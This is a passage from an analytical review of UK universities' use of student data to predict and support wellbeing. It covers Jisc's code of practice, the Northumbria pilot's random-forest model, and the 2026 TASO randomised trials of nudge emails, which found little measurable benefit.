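The ICO's exit report describes this tool as testing compatibility under Article 89(1) of the GDPR, which deals with safeguards for research, archiving and statistics. This description blurs the difference between building a model and using it. Those rules can support reusing enrolment answers to build a model, but they do not make using the answers to choose which students to call compatible with the purpose for which they were collected. A university should therefore complete Annex B separately for development and live use.

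### Objections to profiling students

Cormack and Reeve's *Developing a Code of Practice for Using Data in Wellbeing Support* presents the code as a response to creepiness, lost trust and self-fulfilling predictions.

The code addresses creepiness mainly through openness. Under the code, universities should consult students, explain what data they use, collect no more than necessary and publish their assessments. This helps students who mainly fear secret monitoring, but the explanation itself may make others feel watched. Peck lists night-time building access and use of the course website as possible signs of changed sleep. Both could pass the code's test of a plausible connection to wellbeing, but a student who learns that they are used this way may hesitate to go to the library at midnight. Jisc sets no general limit on how intrusive a useful source may be, and leaves universities to judge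 this in their DPIAs.

Jisc recommends medical standards of confidentiality to protect trust, and restricts sharing to providers of wellbeing support, with narrow exceptions. But the code also allows tutors to operate the system. A tutor who sees an alert may later mark the student's essay or write her a reference, and the alert could influence the tutor's judgment even if it is kept confidential. Giving alerts only to a separate wellbeing team would reduce this risk, though the team would know less about the student's course.

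Callard, Garnett and colleagues (2022) raise a broader concern about how heavily the digital infrastructure behind student mental health support in the UK relies on companies. The code restricts what a supplier may do with data but does not help a university decide how much to depend on suppliers.

Self-fulfilling predictions are the hardest of the three to deal with. A student who hears that she may be struggling could lose confidence and start to struggle, and staff who expect less of her could make this worse. Jisc's advice to support people after false alarms should help when the university recognises the mistake. But if the alert itself caused the decline, the student's later record would make the prediction look correct. To detect this, a university would need to compare her with similar students with the same score whom nobody had contacted. The code calls for data on past cases without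 intervention, but not for a randomised comparison.

Cormack and Reeve, who wrote the code, reported that early feedback suggested the code and tools would increase confidence in exploring wellbeing analytics. This evidence is modest and does not show whether students were safer.

### Use and revision since 2020

The ICO recommended that Jisc keep the code under regular review, using feedback from universities, and Cormack asked readers for their experiences with it. The clearest documented use of either tool is still the informal trial of the DPIA template during the sandbox. Cormack and Keane continued to recommend the code and both annexes after Northumbria's pilot, but gave no example of a university that had completed them. The code refers to the GDPR and the 2018 Act and has no revision note. A university using it now must therefore check its own answers on purpose compatibility against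 the 2025 changes to the law.

Later work has also returned to the idea of a common list of data sources, which Jisc and the ICO set aside in the sandbox. Peck's specification includes an example list, and he notes that some items will not suit every university. Nottingham Trent University's *Wellbeing Analytics Roundtable Notes* describe a system the university is developing from it. Such a list saves a university from working out for itself which data might predict low wellbeing, but the university still has to complete Annex B for each source.

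## What pilots and trials found, 2019 to 2026

Northumbria University built the kind of model that Jisc and the ICO had only discussed in the sandbox. Its pilot ran from 2019 to 2022, and Jisc's evaluation put the model's accuracy at 80%. Three randomised trials in 2024-25 then found no measurable benefit from sending students emails or app messages based on their data. None of the trials used the pilot's wellbeing model, so they are better evidence about whether the messages help than about how well the model predicts.

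### The Northumbria pilot

The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, funded the pilot as one of ten projects in a £6 million mental health competition, according to Kernohan's article for the higher education website Wonkhe, *Data can help predict where students are struggling with wellbeing*. Northumbria University listed Jisc as a technology partner, along with Microsoft and the analytics company Civitas Learning.

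Jisc also evaluated the pilot. Its consultant Jim Keane reported the results in 2024 in *The Office for Students (OfS) mental health analytics project*. In Jisc's *Data analytics predict student wellbeing and support intervention*, he said he hoped that "the benefits of Jisc's learning analytics" would motivate other organisations. Jisc therefore had an interest in the pilot's success. King's College London measured the effects of the later trials, which is a reason to give them more weight.

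At enrolment, Northumbria asked students for explicit consent to use their data for wellbeing support. It also invited them to complete the WHO-5, a five-question survey that scores their wellbeing over the past two weeks from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Of the 28,379 students who completed online enrolment in one year of the pilot, 61% consented and 56% answered the survey, according to the Office for Students. Only 12% answered each of the two repeat surveys emailed later that year. Jisc reported that consent eventually passed 70%.

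Analysts trained the model to predict students' WHO-5 answers. According to UKAuthority's *Jisc has reported on the approach to assessing an initiative*, the university sent five questionnaires, and 75% of its roughly 35,000 students returned at least one. The analysts combined the answers with about 800 variables, such as course logins, library card swipes and whether English was a student's second language. They used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each sorting students by a series of questions about their data. The model could then estimate the wellbeing of students who had consented but not answered the survey.

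Kernohan listed some of the indicators that helped: disability information, extenuating circumstances, changes of circumstance, care leaver status and first language. Students had already told the university most of these facts. They fit better with James Murray's argument for combining what staff know than with Hall's claim that digital footprints reveal a state of mind.

A dedicated member of the counselling and mental health team reviewed a dashboard of students at risk and decided whether to send an email or arrange a phone call. The model did not contact anyone itself, and staff outside the team could not see the dashboard. The university sent 74,717 of these messages, or nudges, during the project, which took considerable manual work. It had also spent a decade improving its data systems before the pilot, which many universities have not done.

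The 80% accuracy figure is hard to interpret because UKAuthority gives neither the share of students with low wellbeing nor the split between false alarms and missed cases. Analysts tested the model properly, on data they had not used to train it. In Northumbria's later trial, 15.9% of participants had low wellbeing, so a model that never flagged anyone there would have been right 84% of the time. The share in the pilot may have been higher, in which case 80% could be a good result. Kernohan read the published evaluation and did not think its evidence showed that the model could predict wellbeing accurately.

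In April 2021, 4.1% of students who received an email about counselling referred themselves (76 of 1,866), compared with 0.3% of the remaining students (86 of about 30,000), according to *Evaluation of the MHCC*, the Office for Students' report on the competition. But the university had emailed students because they had low WHO-5 scores, and these students would have been more likely to seek counselling even without the email.

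The students who came forward seemed to need help. The Office for Students' *Suicide prevention and data analytics* reported that only 17% of the emailed students who referred themselves were already known to the service. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour appeared in 12% of the emailed students' referrals, compared with 5% of others. These are good signs, but they do not establish how many of the students would have referred themselves without an email.

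Estimates of the overall rise in demand also vary. The Office for Students reported an 11% rise in self-referrals compared with 2019, Northumbria staff later cited 20%, and Jisc reported a 50% rise in the team's caseload. Caseload and self-referrals are different measures, and the pandemic had left the university without a normal year for comparison.

Nottingham Trent University has since built its own algorithm from WHO-5 answers and student records. The notes of the university's *Wellbeing Analytics Roundtable* record that students opened the resulting emails more often than the university's average email. After several rounds of refinement, the algorithm's predictions of WHO-5 scores still needed to be more accurate. The university introduced the emails gradually, starting with first-year undergraduates, to avoid overwhelming support services.

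### Three randomised trials

TASO (2026), an evidence centre for higher education, published the results of three randomised trials in March 2026. Random allocation, which the pilot lacked, makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is much more likely to come from the message than from who received it.

Northumbria's trial was the largest. TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) describes how the university divided 13,122 consenting students into three groups in autumn 2024:

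- In the survey group of 4,367, students with a WHO-5 score below 50 at enrolment received a targeted email.
- In the analytics group of 4,367, students with a continuation score below 75% received one. This score is the learning analytics system's estimate of the chance that a student will stay on their course.
- In the control group of 4,388, nobody received an email.

The targeted emails pointed students to either counselling or SilverCloud, an online self-help programme. Everyone else in the survey and analytics groups received a general email about support. The university sent each student one email, in the fourth week of teaching.

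The King's researchers mainly looked at whether students had referred themselves to counselling or SilverCloud by December. They analysed 6,001 higher-risk students, because including everyone would have diluted any effect of the targeted emails. The self-referral rate in each emailed group differed from the control group's by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant effect on withdrawals or later continuation scores.

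Counselling registrations across the whole trial were also similar, with 3.9% of students in the emailed groups completing the service's intake questionnaire, compared with 3.7% in the control group. In the pilot, the figures were 4.1% and 0.3%. Most of the trial's emails were general, but the researchers also compared only the students below each threshold and again found no significant difference. Much of the pilot's gap was therefore probably due to the choice of students. Some emails may also have brought forward referrals that would have happened later in the term, which would raise a one-week count but not a December total.

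Students opened 17.7% of the emails and clicked a link in 2.1%. The average was low mainly because of the general emails; at-risk students opened nearly half of the targeted ones (544 of 1,113). The counselling email went to students who had just reported feeling low (the survey group) and to students the software had flagged as at risk of leaving (the analytics group). In the survey group, 8.9% of recipients clicked a link, compared with 1.9% in the analytics group.

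The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The researchers expected to send targeted emails to between 1,000 and 1,500 students in each group, but only 692 in the survey group and 421 in the analytics group met the thresholds. With so few students, the trial could reliably detect only moderate effects, and one email is unlikely to have that large an effect on whether someone seeks counselling.

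The University of East Anglia tested two versions of an email to students with low attendance. It randomly allocated 3,631 undergraduates to two groups and emailed those who had attended less than 60% of their classes by week five. One group received the usual message of about 700 words and the other a version of about 100. More students acknowledged the short email (28% against 8%), but it made no difference to later attendance or logins. Because both groups received an email, the trial cannot show whether emailing students is better than not emailing them. TASO's general conclusion that nudges had no measurable impact on engagement is therefore broader than this trial supports.

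Interviews at East Anglia suggested why the email's wording might matter so little. One student had spoken to a wellbeing adviser but found the call did not help much with long-term academic problems. Another did not want to discuss personal struggles with a stranger. The email also arrived in week seven, and a student said that going back already felt impossible after missing two weeks of classes.

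TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026) describes the university's trial of app notifications with 2,277 first-year students. Students in the treatment group received a message in weeks 5, 7 or 9 if their attendance over the previous two weeks had been below 60%. The message showed them their engagement data and listed support services. Across both groups, 660 students fell below the threshold at least once, including 327 in the treatment group.

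In the second week after a notification, attendance was 33.7% in the treatment group and 32.9% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was -1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, so a small improvement is possible. Support services were used by 5.8% of the treatment group and 6.1% of the control group. A data-handling error meant that some eligible students did not receive the second notification, which may have hidden part of the effect. Several students found the message motivating, but some found the app's display confusing, and staff described one student who was angry about being watched.

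None of the trials could show whether students felt better. East Anglia's wellbeing survey received eight responses, Staffordshire also received too few to use, and the Northumbria trial measured whether students sought help, not how they felt afterwards.

### Whether the continuation score finds students with low wellbeing

Every participant at Northumbria had both a WHO-5 score and a continuation score, so the trial also tests whether a learning analytics system can find students with low wellbeing.

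| | Continuation score below 75% | Continuation score 75% or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 below 50 | 261 | 1,825 | 2,086 |
| WHO-5 50 or above | 1,007 | 10,029 | 11,036 |
| Total | 1,268 | 11,854 | 13,122 |

The system flagged 261 (12.5%) of the 2,086 students with low wellbeing. Of the 1,268 students it flagged, 20.6% had low wellbeing, only slightly higher than the 15.9% rate among all participants.

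If the two measures were unrelated, about 202 students would have fallen below both thresholds (2,086 × 1,268 ÷ 13,122). The actual number was 59 higher, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The continuation score therefore carries some information about wellbeing, but not enough to choose which students to contact.

The same table shows that a high accuracy figure can mean little. If the continuation score were used as a test for low wellbeing, it would classify 78% of these students correctly, because most of them had neither problem. That is close to the 80% reported for the pilot's model.

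Women were more likely than men to have low WHO-5 wellbeing scores (19.0% against 11.6%), but men were more likely to have low continuation scores (10.8% against 8.7%). A university that relied on the continuation score would therefore shift its attention towards men.

The trial was a fair test of using an existing retention system for wellbeing, but not of wellbeing models in general, because the system was designed to predict who would leave. Students had also completed the WHO-5 at enrolment, several weeks before the emails, and some students' wellbeing may have changed in between. A higher threshold would have caught more students with low wellbeing but also raised more false alarms. A model trained on WHO-5 answers, like the pilot's, might do considerably better. UKAuthority's *Project shows that analytics and dashboard can support students' mental health* reports that Jisc's evaluation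 found wellbeing analytics identified students whom educational analytics missed. The small overlap in the trial is consistent with that.

TASO suggests that money worries or academic difficulties may separately cause both low wellbeing and low engagement. Hall's student who missed classes to earn money for rent would fit this explanation. She might need a hardship grant more than an email about counselling.

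### How consent limited coverage

Northumbria asked students for consent in stages, and some declined at each one. Of 24,575 enrolled students, 86.8% agreed to learning analytics, and 61.5% also agreed to the use of their wellbeing data. After a further question about joining the trial, 13,298 (54.1%) remained. Data cleaning reduced this to 13,122 (53.4%), although the technical report gives 54.1% for this smaller number.

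The last stage applied only to the research, so 61.5% is the better guide to what a consent-based service could cover. Suppose 100 students have low wellbeing and consent at the same rate as everyone else. About 62 would let the university use their wellbeing data. The continuation score would flag about eight of them, and three or four would open the email. If the university used the WHO-5 answers directly, it could email all 62, and about 33 would open the message. This comparison favours the survey, because low wellbeing is defined here as a low survey score. Even so, the survey reaches far more of the students who say they feel low without searching anyone's logins, which matters for the legal test of necessity.

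Students who refuse may also differ from those who agree. Women were more likely than men to allow the use of their wellbeing data (64.5% against 58.1%). In the pilot, Black students were the ethnic group most likely to consent but least likely to complete the WHO-5, so the model was trained on fewer of their answers. The King's researchers thought higher-risk students might have been more likely to refuse, but they could not check this.

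In the evaluation, Keane accepted that consent was right for a research project but thought it could be unhelpful in an everyday service, where a university might have legal or safeguarding reasons not to let students opt out. Neither the pilot nor the Northumbria trial tested the alternative in Jisc's code, a service for all students that does not rely on consent. Nobody yet knows how many more students such a service would help, or how many would object to it.

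### The case for continuing

Before the trials, wellbeing analytics had strong official support. In 2024 the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce, sponsored by the Department for Education, wrote that analytics gave universities early information they could use to provide effective preventive support. It agreed to consider how to encourage more universities to adopt analytics. The taskforce expected Jisc's forthcoming evaluation to show that accurate prediction was possible, and said the main obstacles were poor data, limited resources and too few champions.

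Edward Peck, who led the taskforce, was also vice-chancellor of Nottingham Trent, which was developing its own system. His *Student analytics*, produced with Jisc's support, used the Northumbria pilot as a model of best practice. Much of the official case therefore depended on one pilot and on people closely involved in this kind of work.

The trials weaken that case but do not settle it. Wonkhe's *Nudge emails don't work but humans do* concluded that analytics identify the wrong people and that emailing the right people makes no difference. The overlap figures support the first conclusion for continuation scores. The second is less certain, because the trial could have missed a small effect and one email is very limited support. The pilot's service included repeated surveys, case reviews by a trained member of staff, and phone calls.

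Prediction may also be useful in practice because enrolment surveys soon go out of date and few students answer later ones. In the pilot, 6% of respondents had very low wellbeing at enrolment, compared with 29% of those who answered later in the year. Some of that rise may reflect who chose to reply, but a model that updated with students' records could in principle find people whose wellbeing fell after October. To justify using such a model, a university would need to show that it finds these students more reliably than the continuation score did.

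Staff at Northumbria saw some value in the emails. Six of the 14 practitioners in the counselling team joined a focus group three weeks after the university sent the emails. All six considered referrals from nudges a legitimate part of their job, and they thought students who came this way generally needed the service. But they had not noticed a surge in demand like the one that followed earlier nudges, and they attributed this to the half-term timing and the number of emails students receive. They did not want to choose which students to contact. One worried about being given a list of 100 names and feeling responsible for years for the students who never replied.

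They also said they could not meet much more demand without more staff. The null result is therefore harder to call a simple failure, because a much more effective email might have created a waiting list. Kernohan had argued that a mistaken message does little harm, since a student who doesn't need help can ignore it. That is reasonable for an email, but less so if the student takes a counselling appointment that someone else needed.

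TASO announced the trial results under the headline *Data-driven student wellbeing support no match for human connection*. On the same day it published a separate report on more personal support: gym and art sessions at St Mary's University and coaching for 30 students at Leeds Trinity University. Students described benefits, but these small evaluations did not compare personal support with emails, so they do not support the headline's claim that human connection works better. Richards's *Seeing the whole student* reported on a 2026 Jisc survey that covered how universities use student data but not whether students benefit.

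TASO advises universities not to dismiss nudges and to keep testing their timing, wording and thresholds. It also suggests evaluating a simpler service, in which a university asks students about their wellbeing at enrolment and immediately directs those with low scores to support. At Northumbria, the email came four to 12 weeks after the survey.
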